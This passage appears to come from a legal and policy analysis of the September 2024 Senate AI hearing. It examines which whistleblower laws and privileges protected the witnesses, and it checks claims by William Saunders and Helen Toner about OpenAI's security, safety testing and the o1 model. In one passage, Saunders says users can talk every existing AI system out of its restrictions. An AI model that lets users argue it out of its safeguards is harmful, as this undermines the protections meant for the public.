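Lawrence Lessig, who had also represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, was the best-known adviser to OpenAI's former staff. He offered to represent Kokotajlo for free after Vox's first report, and Kokotajlo passed his name on to others. By mid-June Lessig was representing 15 former OpenAI employees, according to Gazetteer SF. Seven former OpenAI employees had signed the Right to Warn letter, so at least eight of his clients had not signed it.

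Saunders may have been one of the 15. AIWI writes that Lessig represented the group behind the letter, but *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024), a podcast episode from late June, refers only to "some of those employees". Gazetteer SF named only Kokotajlo. Lessig refused to reveal what he was telling his clients, as a lawyer should. Even if Saunders was a client in June, Lessig may not have advised him on his Senate testimony in September, and none of these accounts says that he did.

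Kohn, whose firm also offered help, advised AI staff that the safest way to report was a confidential, anonymous complaint to the SEC or to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets. Firms like his usually earn a share of any payment their client receives, which gives them a reason to recommend these agencies. But the advice was sound for anyone with evidence of a financial violation, since an employer cannot easily punish someone it cannot identify. The four Senate witnesses instead testified publicly, under their own names.

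Nonprofits such as the Government Accountability Project and the National Whistleblower Center had years of experience with whistleblowers in other fields. But in the summer of 2024, an AI insider had to know they existed and persuade them that a worry about an AI model fell within their work. Most services designed for AI staff came later.

Senate staff can also help a witness by explaining how a hearing works, warning of likely questions and arranging to receive sensitive material in private. Grassley's staff had also shown that they would press a company for documents. But Senate staff work for the senators, whose interest in a revealing hearing may conflict with a witness's interest in not being sued. A witness's conversations with staff also lack the legal privilege that protects conversations with the witness's own lawyer.

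### How the witnesses prepared

The testimony contains some evidence of preparation. The Senate's standing rules generally require witnesses to submit a written statement at least a day in advance, and Blumenthal quoted from Toner's statement when he first questioned her. Saunders must have finished his statement late, because it mentions OpenAI's o1 model, which was announced on 12 September, five days before he testified. In it he also praised the framework for AI regulation that Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed, so he had evidently looked at the subcommittee's work.

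The witnesses seem to have known something about one another's testimony. Saunders wrote that he and his fellow witnesses might have different specific concerns but could find common ground. According to Hendrix's transcript, Mitchell told Senator Durbin that "some of our written testimonies" covered the gaps in AI research she was describing. The witnesses could have read one another's statements shortly before the hearing, so neither remark shows that they had coordinated.

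Saunders had also made much of his case in public before the hearing. On 22 August, less than four weeks before he testified to the Senate subcommittee, he and Kokotajlo sent California's governor and legislative leaders the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. It supported SB 1047, a state AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. "We cannot wait for Congress to act", they wrote. They accused the company of deploying GPT-4 prematurely in India, of a major security breach and of demanding that departing staff stay silent or risk losing their equity. They linked to published news reports for most of these charges, a sensible precaution for people still bound by confidentiality.

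It is unclear whether any of the four witnesses had a lawyer for the hearing, or whether anyone reviewed their drafts for confidential material. Toner's careful reference to her confidentiality obligations might reflect legal advice, but a former director and experienced policy researcher could easily have thought of it herself. Blumenthal said he respected the limits on what she could say, which suggests that the subject had come up beforehand, though he could also have guessed that a former director would have them.

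It is also unclear whether the witnesses told their former companies what they planned to say. If Saunders's agreement contained the consent requirement that Kohn had described to the SEC, and if that requirement applied to disclosures to Congress, OpenAI could have argued that he needed its permission before disclosing anything confidential. But asking would have given the company a chance to refuse or to send a warning letter before he testified.

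## Which laws protected the witnesses on the day

On 17 September 2024, no federal statute gave private-sector workers a general right to tell Congress what they knew about their employers. Federal civil servants have had such a right since 1912. Everyone else depended on narrower laws, which the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* lists. Each protects a particular class of people and has its own procedure. A witness was therefore protected only if a single law covered her job, the people she told, the subject she spoke about and the harm she suffered.

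The First Amendment did not protect the witnesses from OpenAI, Google or Meta, because it restrains the government and these are private companies. Courts also allow people to give up some of their freedom of speech by contract.

### Sarbanes-Oxley

The whistleblower provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18, § 1514A* (2023), came closer than any other federal law to covering what the four witnesses did, because it protects reports to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress". It also protects reports to federal regulators, law enforcement agencies and the employee's own superiors. A covered employer may not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten or harass an employee for making such a report.

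The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct she reports amounts to mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, breaks an SEC rule, or breaks a federal law against defrauding shareholders. An engineer who warns that a model could help someone make a biological weapon is not describing any of these. She might be if the company had assured investors that it had tested for that danger and she knew it had not. A lawyer for an AI insider would therefore look for a misleading statement to investors about the safety concern.

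An employee who wins a retaliation case gets her job back with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. She must complain to the Secretary of Labor within 180 days of the retaliation or of learning about it, and she can go to federal court if the Secretary has not decided the case within 180 days of her complaint. Her employer cannot use a contract to make her waive these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration.

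The provision applies to companies that have registered securities with the SEC or must file reports with it, and to subsidiaries and affiliates included in their consolidated accounts. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, qualify. This requirement was an obstacle for Saunders because his former employer, OpenAI, was private, and Microsoft, its largest investor, did not consolidate OpenAI's accounts with its own.

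Sarbanes-Oxley also forbids retaliation by a public company's contractors, and in Lawson v. FMR (2014) the Supreme Court held that this protects the contractors' own employees. Saunders could have argued that OpenAI was Microsoft's contractor because it supplied Microsoft with models. But lower courts have tended to confine Lawson to fraud connected with the public company or with the contractor's work for it, so a complaint about how OpenAI ran its own safety programme would have been unlikely to succeed.

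Sarbanes-Oxley probably did not protect the other three witnesses on the day either. Toner had been a director, not an employee. Mitchell and Harris had worked for covered companies, but they were not reporting fraud and had already left. Labor Department regulations count former employees as employees, but the statute forbids discrimination in the "terms and conditions of employment", and it is hard to see what those are for someone who left years ago.

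The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 has a broader ban on retaliation, which also applies to private companies. But in Digital Realty v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court limited it to people who have first reported to the SEC. Nobody has said publicly whether any of the four had done so.

### Rule 21F-17

The complaint that Kohn's firm filed against OpenAI relied on SEC Rule 21F-17. The government's online text of the rule, eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, prohibits "any action to impede" someone from talking directly to SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, except one that covers certain information related to a client's legal representation.

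Rule 21F-17(a) binds every "person", so it covers private companies, and it protects every "individual", so it could cover a former director such as Toner as well as a former employee. After the SEC announced seven more settlements under the rule, the lawyer Keith Paul Bishop called the rule "outrageously broad" in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?* and questioned whether the agency had the power to make it, which courts do not decide when companies settle.

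The rule protects only communication with the SEC. OpenAI could not lawfully have stopped Saunders from telling SEC staff about a securities violation, but it could still have objected if he told a senator the same thing. The SEC enforces the rule, usually with a fine, and individuals cannot sue for damages under it.

Saunders's lawyer could also have made a more ambitious argument under the Securities Exchange Act. When a contract violates the SEC's rules, the Act voids the contractual rights of the party that broke them. The lawyer could have argued that OpenAI could therefore not enforce the offending clauses at all, even against testimony to the Senate. A judge might well have struck out the clauses only to the extent that they blocked reports to the SEC. No court has ruled on this question for OpenAI's agreements.

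### The immunity for trade secrets

In 2016 Congress created an immunity for whistleblowers who disclose trade secrets. It protects any "individual", so both Toner and Saunders could have used it. Under section 1833(b), which appears with the U.S. Code's *Title 18, § 1832* (2023), nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for a disclosure made in confidence to an attorney or a federal, state or local government official, and "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

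Testimony at a televised hearing is not given in confidence. Saunders could have met that condition by giving technical details to Senate staff in a private meeting, assuming that senators and their staff are "government officials". They probably are in the ordinary sense, but the section does not define the phrase. The second condition would have been harder to meet, since a witness who wants Congress to pass a law because the present law allows something dangerous is not reporting a violation.

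It is also debatable whether the immunity stops a company from suing for breach of contract. A company would point out that the text mentions only liability under trade-secret law. The witness would answer that confidentiality agreements cover most of the trade secrets employees know, so the immunity would protect hardly anyone if companies could still sue for breach.

Employers must mention the immunity in any contract about confidential information, or have the contract refer to a policy document on reporting violations. A company that does neither can still sue, but it cannot recover exemplary (punitive-style) damages or its legal fees from the employee. The immunity does not cover obtaining the material unlawfully, for instance by breaking into a colleague's account.

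Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that this would harm the owner. A witness who only wants to inform senators is not seeking anyone's economic benefit, so the four witnesses had little reason to fear prosecution for this crime.

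### California's Labor Code

The most promising of these laws for an AI insider was the main whistleblower statute in California, where OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters. The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) bars employers from preventing an employee from testifying before "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry", or from retaliating if the employee does. It covers more than fraud, requiring only that the employee have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of any state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule.

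An employer who retaliates may owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, as well as remedies such as lost pay. The court can also make the employer pay the employee's legal fees, which matters to someone suing a company with far more money.

A Senate subcommittee holding a hearing seems to count as a public body under the section. OpenAI could have argued that California's legislators meant only their own state's bodies, though the wording doesn't say so. A better defence would have been that the section protects employees, and Saunders no longer was one. One clause forbids an employer to punish someone for whistleblowing in a former job, but it is aimed at the new employer. It would stop a California company that had hired Saunders from mistreating him over protected reports he made while at OpenAI. It is much less clear whether it would stop OpenAI from excluding him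 from a tender offer seven months after he resigned.

Toner had never been an OpenAI employee. Mitchell's best claim under the section probably concerned Google firing her in February 2021, since she said she had been raising concerns about race and gender inequity inside the company, and discrimination is illegal. But employees generally have three years to sue under the section, and that period had ended by the time she testified. Harris did not accuse Meta of punishing him.

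The section also has an exception that lets an employer enforce rules to keep trade secrets confidential and take action against employees who break them. If an engineer's evidence of a violation is itself a trade secret, the company will say the exception applies, and she would do better to rely on the federal immunity and speak in private.

### Obstruction and retaliation as crimes

If OpenAI had written to Saunders on 16 September threatening to destroy his finances unless he cancelled his appearance, the letter could have been a crime under two sections of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Section 1505 makes it a crime to obstruct a congressional committee's inquiry "corruptly", by threats or force, or by a threatening letter. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. Section 1512 makes it a crime to intimidate someone into withholding testimony from an official proceeding, including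 one before Congress.

Both crimes apply whatever the witness intends to talk about, including conduct that is dangerous but legal. However, the same chapter of the code exempts genuine and lawful legal representation in connection with a proceeding. A polite letter from OpenAI's lawyers reminding Saunders of his confidentiality agreement would probably have been lawful, even though it might have frightened him as much as an illegal threat.

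After the hearing, a witness depends on a different section of the U.S. Code, *Retaliating against a witness, victim, or an informant*, which gives testimony to Congress less protection than a tip to the police. Anyone who physically injures a witness or damages the witness's "tangible property" in retaliation for testimony in an official proceeding can go to prison for up to 20 years. This provision does not cover dismissal or the loss of vested equity, because neither is a bodily injury or damage to tangible property.

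A separate clause makes it a crime to interfere with someone's job or livelihood in revenge, with a maximum sentence of ten years. It protects only people who gave a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. The code defines such officers as people with authority to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute offences, or to supervise that work. Senators investigate in order to make laws and oversee the government, so they probably do not count. The clause would cover an engineer whose manager dismissed her for telling an FBI agent about a crime at her company, but it probably would not cover her if she had told only the subcommittee.

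Even a conviction would not by itself give the witness her job or her equity back.

### Defamation and the witness privilege

The witnesses had far better protection against claims that they had damaged someone's reputation. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, gives a legislative witness an absolute privilege against defamation claims. The federal court for the District of New Hampshire quoted the privilege's two conditions: the witness must speak as part of the proceeding or in communications preliminary to it, and the statement must have "some relation to the proceeding". Because the privilege is absolute, it applies even if the witness spoke out of malice, and the remedy for a deliberate lie is prosecution for perjury.

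*Yip v. Pagano*, a 1985 case in the federal district court for New Jersey, shows how strong the privilege can be. A witness had told Congress that Hon Yip was suspected of international drug smuggling and had passed almost $400,000 of illicit money through two Atlantic City casinos. Yip sued for $80 million. The court held that the privilege barred the claim, and the appeals court affirmed.

Section 47 of California's Civil Code gives the same protection. In FindLaw's text, a statement made in "any legislative proceeding" is privileged. Toner could therefore answer Hawley's question about Altman, and Harris could criticise Hugging Face, with little fear of a defamation claim. Some states give witnesses less protection. According to Justia's copy of *Richard Vultaggio v. Caryl Yasko*, a defendant asked Wisconsin's Supreme Court in 1998 to adopt the absolute privilege for legislative witnesses.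 The court gave her only a conditional one, which a speaker can lose by abusing it. She had volunteered her remarks at a city council meeting, and a court in Washington or California would be unlikely to treat sworn Senate testimony the same way.

The privilege plainly covers a written statement that a witness submits for a scheduled hearing, but it may not cover a memorandum sent to a congressional office months earlier. In *Webster v. Sun Company Inc*, a 1984 decision available on OpenJurist, an inventor sued over a memorandum disparaging his device, and the parties disputed whether the privilege could cover a document from a time when no relevant hearing was under way. An insider who starts talking to Senate staff before they have planned a hearing faces the same uncertainty.

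The witness privilege does not cover what a witness says to reporters in the corridor afterwards, though other defences may apply. In Chishti v. Spottiswoode, the D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, applied the privilege to Tatiana Spottiswoode's testimony to Congress. For the later statements that she and her lawyer made to the press and on social media, the court relied on the First Amendment's protection of opinion and a separate privilege for fair reports of official proceedings. Months before the Senate hearing, Toner had accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information. Repeating the charge to senators was privileged, but that did not make her original statement privileged.

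### Does the privilege stop a contract claim?

OpenAI would have had little reason to sue Saunders for defamation when it could sue him for breaking his confidentiality agreement instead. Courts have disagreed for decades about whether the privilege also blocks that claim, and in California's leading early case the court ruled against the witness.

In *ITT Telecom Products Corp. v. Dooley*, Presiding Justice Agliano (1989) held that section 47 barred ITT's trade-secret claim against Gerald Dooley, a former employee, but did not allow him "to voluntarily breach an express confidentiality agreement". Dooley had signed a promise in 1967 not to disclose his employer's confidential information, and the telecommunications company ITT later took over the contract. Within months of his leaving ITT in 1982, a consulting firm hired him, at $600 to $800 a day, to help a customer in a legal dispute with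 ITT over a telephone switching system. ITT sued him for breach of contract and disclosing trade secrets.

The court treated the same words as privileged against the trade-secret claim but not the contract claim. It reasoned that the trade-secret claim was a tort, a wrong defined by the general law, which can give way when courts need evidence. Dooley had agreed to the contractual duty himself. In the court's view, society's interest in accurate judicial proceedings outweighed ITT's property but not Dooley's promise.

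Saunders could have argued that his case differed from Dooley's. Saunders was giving evidence to lawmakers about a danger to the public, while Dooley sold his help to one side of a commercial dispute, so a court might have weighed the competing interests differently. Saunders could also have argued that at least his exit agreement was unenforceable, which Dooley never argued about his own agreement. But section 47 covers legislative and judicial proceedings in the same subdivision, and OpenAI would have said that the same rule must apply to both.

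Later California decisions differ on whether the privilege bars contract claims. In *Wentland v. Wass* (2005), the appeals court allowed a claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement that set damages at $30,000 for a breach. In a 2022 decision (Counsel Stack, 2022), another panel held that the privilege barred all of a man's claims arising from his divorce case, including two for breach of contract, though it also had other reasons for rejecting those two.

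The California Supreme Court left the matter unsettled in *Olson v. Doe* in January 2022. Two neighbours had signed a one-page agreement "not to disparage one another" after one of them sought a restraining order. She later sued him for sexual battery, among other things, and he claimed that her lawsuit broke the agreement. The court held that the clause did not cover statements in litigation, so it did not need to decide whether the privilege applied (Liu, 2022).

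Liu's reasoning still helped a witness somewhat. He noted that the right to petition the government includes testifying, and he was reluctant to read a vague promise as giving up that right. If OpenAI had sued in California, Saunders could also have filed an early motion to strike, as the neighbour did, on the ground that the suit attacked speech or petitioning. OpenAI would then have had to show that its suit had at least minimal merit before going further. But Liu accepted that people can validly contract not to speak or petition, and OpenAI's exit agreement was much more explicit than the neighbours' short handwritten promise.

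Courts elsewhere are also divided. In the Spottiswoode case, the D.C. Circuit held that the District of Columbia's privilege barred both the defamation claim and a contract claim over her testimony to Congress. That decision is the closest to Saunders's situation and a strong precedent for future witnesses, but a lawyer advising Saunders before the hearing could not have cited it or the trial ruling it upheld. The trial judge ruled on 30 September 2024, thirteen days after the AI hearing, and the D.C. Circuit ruled in July 2026. New York Appellate Digest's *The Litigation Privilege Which Applies to Defamation Actions Was Not Applicable Here* (2025) reports the opposite result in New York. The defendant in that case had allegedly threatened to give damaging testimony unless the plaintiffs met his demands, which probably counted against him.

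If OpenAI had sued Saunders, the two sides would probably have argued first over which jurisdiction's law applied. Saunders had worked for a San Francisco company but testified in Washington. He would have wanted District of Columbia law, and OpenAI would have wanted California law.

### Why senators have more protection

A senator could have read out the same confidential information that morning without these legal risks. Under Article I of the Constitution, nobody may question members of Congress "in any other Place" about their speech or debate in either House. Judge Henderson (2015) of the D.C. Circuit described this as absolute immunity from suit for conduct in the legislative arena. The U.S. Supreme Court has likewise said that the Constitution itself gives members an absolute privilege.

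The Speech or Debate Clause is meant to keep legislators independent of presidents and judges. It protects members, and in some circumstances the aides who act for them, because they do the legislating. It does not cover witnesses, who only supply information. A witness's privilege comes from state law, the common law of the District of Columbia, or statutes such as section 47, and judges or legislatures can narrow it in ways they cannot narrow a constitutional protection.

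Even a senator loses the protection outside legislative work. Senator William Proxmire gave mocking "Golden Fleece" awards to agencies for spending he considered wasteful. Ronald Hutchinson, a scientist whose research some of those agencies had sponsored, sued him for defamation. In 1979, the Supreme Court let the suit continue because the clause did not cover newsletters and press releases.

The Pentagon Papers case shows how this difference can affect an insider. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee he chaired. The Supreme Court held that the clause protected him and his aide for what they did at the hearing. Daniel Ellsberg, who had copied and leaked the papers, went on trial and escaped conviction only because of the government's misconduct. A senator's right to publish a document likewise gives no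 immunity to the AI insider who provided it.

### Invitation, subpoena and oath

The four witnesses had most likely accepted invitations to testify. In Hendrix's transcript, Hawley thanked them for "being willing to speak up" and Blumenthal praised them for coming forward. Neither senator mentioned a subpoena as he opened the hearing, and no subpoena to any of the four appears to be public. This isn't conclusive, because committees sometimes issue a "friendly" subpoena to a willing witness who wants to be able to say that the law required the testimony.

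That kind of subpoena could have helped Saunders with his biggest legal problem by letting him argue that he had no choice. In the ITT case, Agliano stressed that Dooley had spoken voluntarily and noted that nobody claimed a court had compelled him. California law excuses a person from performing a contract when the law prevents it, and many confidentiality agreements allow disclosures that the law requires. Saunders would still have had to keep to what the subcommittee demanded, because a subpoena does not excuse everything a witness volunteers.

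California's Civil Code protects some people who have only been asked to testify. In contracts made since 2019, it voids terms that waive a person's right to testify in a legislative proceeding about the other party's alleged crimes or sexual harassment. This protection applies if the person has received a subpoena or a written request from "the legislature", which may mean only California's. It does not cover testimony about a company's careless safety testing.

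A subpoena would have made little difference to the defamation risk, since the Restatement's privilege does not depend on one. Nor would a subpoena have made a dangerous but legal practice a "suspected violation of law" for trade-secret immunity.

A witness under subpoena who refuses to answer a relevant question risks prosecution for contempt of Congress, and a private confidentiality agreement is not a recognised excuse. Toner testified voluntarily, so she could fairly comfortably limit her answers to what her confidentiality obligations allowed. If she had been under subpoena, a less patient senator could have insisted on an answer.

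The oath added another duty, whether or not there was a subpoena. All four swore to tell "the whole truth", which does not oblige a witness to volunteer every secret she knows but does make a misleading half-answer legally risky. Perjury requires a false statement, but the federal definition of acting "corruptly" in a congressional inquiry includes making misleading statements and withholding information for an improper purpose. A witness whose contract limits what she can say should therefore say that she is leaving something out, as Toner did, rather than give an answer that sounds complete.

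### Three disclosures

The table applies these laws to two things Saunders told the subcommittee and one invented case. Saunders described his exit agreement and said that weak security would have let staff steal OpenAI's models. In the invented case, an engineer at a private California AI company testifies by invitation and gives the subcommittee an internal memo showing that managers cut short a safety test that no law required.

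| Law or privilege | Saunders on his exit agreement | Saunders on weak security | The engineer's memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Right audience and arguably right subject, but OpenAI was private | Only with evidence of fraud; OpenAI was private | No |
| Rule 21F-17 | Protects a report to the SEC, not to the Senate | Same, if it suggests a securities violation | No |
| Trade-secret immunity | Hardly needed: contract terms are rarely trade secrets | No: he spoke in public and alleged no violation | No: she suspects no violation |
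| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Best fit, but unsettled for a former employee before Congress | Weak, unless he reasonably suspected a violation | No |
| Crime of obstructing Congress | Yes, against threats that obstruct the inquiry | Yes | Yes |
| Crime of retaliation | Only against injury or damage to tangible property | Same | Same |
| Witness privilege against defamation | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the memo relates to the hearing |
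| Witness privilege against contract claims | Courts disagree | Courts disagree | Courts disagree, and taking the memo is a separate problem |

Of Saunders's disclosures, his account of OpenAI's exit agreement had the most legal protection and needed it least. The agreement may have broken both California wage law and Rule 21F-17, so he had reasonable cause to think he was describing a violation. The senators had probably read about it already, but the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that a report can be protected even if the recipient knows of the violation. By September 2024 OpenAI had also released most former staff from their non-disparagement terms, and it could hardly have claimed that a widely reported contract was still confidential.

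Saunders's testimony on security was riskier. At the time, no federal rule set a general standard for how securely AI companies had to store their models, so a lapse was not necessarily illegal. He testified that OpenAI publicly claimed to take security seriously but did not prioritise it internally, and a lawyer might have found a violation of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids companies to deceive consumers. If he reasonably believed that OpenAI had deceived consumers, the Labor Code might have covered his testimony. However, he did not accuse the company of breaking that law, and his best defence to a contract claim would probably have been the witness privilege, on which California courts disagree.

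The engineer is in the worst position, although her memo could be the most useful evidence the subcommittee receives. When Toner raised this gap at the hearing, Blumenthal agreed that a failure to develop safety features might fall outside "a strict reading of whistleblower laws", according to Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024). The witness privilege may protect what she says about the memo and even handing it over, but in California it covers only communications, so if she had copied the memo from a folder she had no permission to open, the company could sue her for that.

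If the memo shows that the company had promised investors a full test, she has possible evidence of fraud and can take it to the SEC, protected by Rule 21F-17 and the Dodd-Frank Act. Otherwise, she would be safer asking the subcommittee to subpoena the memo from the company than copying it herself. But the subcommittee would need to know what to ask for, and telling its staff that the memo exists might itself break her confidentiality agreement.

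## What the witnesses disclosed and what they held back

None of the four witnesses gave the subcommittee an internal company document. They attached an open letter, research papers and press articles to their statements, and the senators had only their word for everything else. Much of what they said about the companies was general or already public. Saunders made the most specific claims, and the senators asked him hardly anything about them.

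### Security at OpenAI

Saunders's most serious claim was that weak access controls would have let him and hundreds of colleagues steal GPT-4. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and Saunders resigned in February 2024, so the weakness must have existed at some point in those eighteen months. "Hundreds" may have meant most of the company. A New York Times article that Harris attached to his statement mentions 375 employees at OpenAI's offices in November 2022, though the company grew quickly after that.

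Saunders did not say how the weaknesses worked, whether OpenAI had fixed them, or whether anyone had used them. In his written statement, he said "engineers" could have stolen the models, but in Hendrix's transcript he says "employees", which could be a wider group. When Blumenthal later asked about incentives, Saunders suggested a cause of the weaknesses. He said that one of OpenAI's goals was "maintaining research velocity" and that the company was reluctant to adopt a more secure system if it would slow its researchers down.

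Others had already criticised OpenAI's security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former colleague of Saunders, said on a podcast in June 2024 that he had found it "egregiously insufficient" and had written an internal memo about it. In July, The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023, but not the systems that held its models. Saunders described a different weakness, that ordinary staff could take the models themselves. This may well have been new to the public, and Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024), a news report from the day of the hearing, quoted it.

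OpenAI should have records of who could access its models and when, so an auditor could also check Saunders's claim. But no senator asked him when the problem began or whether it had ended.

### Deadlines and safety testing

Saunders credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities, but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He gave no example in his speech. In answer to Blumenthal, he said the company would start telling customers that a product would ship by a certain date, and the amount of safety work would then depend on the time left and on office politics.

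By then the press had reported that OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4o, which Grassley had raised with the company in August. Saunders had left three months before that model came out, so he did not witness its testing. If he was right, though, the GPT-4o episode was not a one-off, because OpenAI was already in the habit of setting the release date first when he worked there. His account adds evidence of that habit to the newspaper story, but it is less specific because he named no model or date.

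Toner made a similar point in her written statement, but only about "some companies", where launch dates determined how much safety work staff could fit in beforehand. She asked the senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way.

OpenAI's release of o1-preview five days before the hearing was a better-documented example. This was the first public version of its o1 model, and OpenAI published a report on its safety tests, the *o1 system card*, alongside it. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, received an early version of the model on 26 August and a later one on 3 September, and its testing ended on 9 September. METR found that the models did no better than the best public model on its tasks, but it could not confidently put an upper limit on what they could do, partly because small changes to its set-up improved the results so much.

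This was a published case of an independent tester having only days to examine a new model, and Saunders could have cited it at no risk to himself. It does not prove that OpenAI rushed its testing as a whole, since the company had run its own tests throughout training and other outside experts had access from early August.

### The Superalignment team and the three-year estimate

Saunders told the subcommittee that the Superalignment team no longer existed and that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. All of this was already public. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on X when he left in May 2024 that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities. That month Fortune reported that the team had never received the computing power OpenAI had promised.

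Blumenthal read parts of Leike's posts aloud and asked all four witnesses whether they agreed. Saunders said Leike had been his manager for much of his time at OpenAI. He thought Leike meant that the company was unprepared for models that could help novices make biological weapons or carry out unprecedented cyberattacks. It would have to protect such models from theft and find a way to stop users from talking them out of their restrictions, which he said users could do with every existing system. Saunders was interpreting the posts and did not report anything Leike had told him in private.

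In his statement, Saunders called it plausible that a company could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in as little as three years. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. At the end of the hearing, when Blumenthal asked the witnesses when AI would be as smart as people, Saunders said he had put at least a 10% chance on "something that could be catastrophically dangerous" within about three years. That was his estimate of the chance that such a system will exist. He did not estimate the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, which would be lower.

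This forecast was one engineer's opinion, but Saunders also testified that many people inside OpenAI talked about similar possibilities. Toner supported him, telling the senators that many people at the leading companies thought AGI achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. She said the biggest disconnect she saw was between those expectations and how outsiders talked about AGI. But she too relied on public material where she could, quoting remarks that Altman, Amodei and Sutskever had already made in public to show that company leaders feared disaster.

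### Two claims about o1

Saunders told the senators about two of o1's results, one about biological weapons and the other from a programming contest. He had left OpenAI seven months before the company announced the model, and both results were in documents it had published on 12 September.

He called o1 the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, since it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had written almost the same thing, rating the model's risk in this area "medium" (on a scale from low to critical) because it could help experts with "the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat". The word "first" was also fair, at least for OpenAI's own models, since the company had rated GPT-4o "low", according to *OpenAI says o1-preview can't meaningfully help novices make chemical and biological weapons*, an essay posted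 on the Effective Altruism Forum the following month.

Saunders did not mention that, later in the system card, OpenAI considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. OpenAI also wrote that the models do not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because that takes laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. A senator who heard only the testimony could have been more alarmed than the published finding justified.

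OpenAI's reassurance was also open to question. In its tests, biology experts judging accuracy preferred answers from a version of the model without the final safety training to those of human experts 72% of the time. Six biologists who worked with that version for a week all found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. The Effective Altruism Forum essay argued that the company's results did not clearly show that novices were no threat. Saunders did not make this argument, though he evidently knew the difference between helping experts and helping novices, since he treated help for novices as a danger of future models when he discussed Leike's posts.

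The contest claim was less accurate. Saunders said that he had trained for years in high school for a prestigious international computer science competition, and that OpenAI's new system had gone "from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal", doing better than he had. He evidently meant the International Olympiad in Informatics, though he did not name it. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), a version of o1 trained further on programming competed under the same conditions as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile.

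The gold-medal score came from a separate experiment in which OpenAI allowed the model 10,000 submissions per problem, 200 times the limit. The model scored about 362 points, just above the gold threshold. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Shu and colleagues, 2025), a later OpenAI paper, confirmed the 49th-percentile result in the live contest. The system did not win a bronze medal there, though The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* describes the result as a narrow miss.

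Saunders was right that OpenAI's systems were getting better at competitive programming. In simulated contests on the website Codeforces, GPT-4o did better than 11% of human competitors and the specially trained model did better than 93%. In 2025 an OpenAI system reached a gold-level score at the Olympiad within the contestants' limits on time and submissions. But no OpenAI system had done so by September 2024, and nobody at the hearing corrected him.

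This looks like an honest mistake from reading a company announcement too quickly, not perjury. An oath gives a witness a strong reason to be truthful, but it does not make him an authority on things he has only read about. Although Saunders testified to both under oath, his memory of OpenAI's access controls deserves more weight than his summary of a blog post.

### Toner's answers to Blumenthal and Hawley

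Toner wrote in her statement that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Blumenthal read the sentence back to her and asked what she had in mind, as far as she could discuss it.

She replied that there had "now been enough public reporting" of incidents to show what she meant, and gave two. In the first, OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint deployment safety board to review products that used OpenAI's models. While the board was still new, Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without its approval. In the second, which happened after she had left, people inside OpenAI raised concerns that the company could not fully carry out its safety commitments before launching GPT-4o. OpenAI launched the model a day before a Google event. She said there were more examples but did not give them.

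The Indian launch was already public. Kokotajlo had described it to The New York Times in June, and he and Saunders had mentioned it in their August letter to California's leaders. Toner may have learned of it as a director, since she was on the board at the time, but she presented it as something the press had reported. The senators could not tell whether she was confirming the story from her own knowledge or repeating what she had read.

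Hawley asked Toner to elaborate, as far as she was able, on her accusation that Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes. After her caveat about confidentiality, Toner said that one process she had been thinking of was the deployment safety board, and she mentioned Microsoft's breach again.

This told the public a little more than before, because it connected her accusation to a particular process. But she did not say what Altman had told the directors about it, what was wrong with his account, or how they found out. Her wording also leaves it unclear whether Altman's alleged inaccuracy concerned the launch in India or only the process in general. She then praised the idea of OpenAI's newer Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for catastrophic risks, but was worried by press reports that the company had reassigned the respected expert it had hired to run the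 team behind it.

Hawley then read out Altman's May 2023 testimony, including his assurance that OpenAI tested extensively and brought in external experts before releasing any new system. Hawley asked Toner whether the testimony was accurate. She answered that "it is possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way", and that what mattered was how much testing was enough and who decided.

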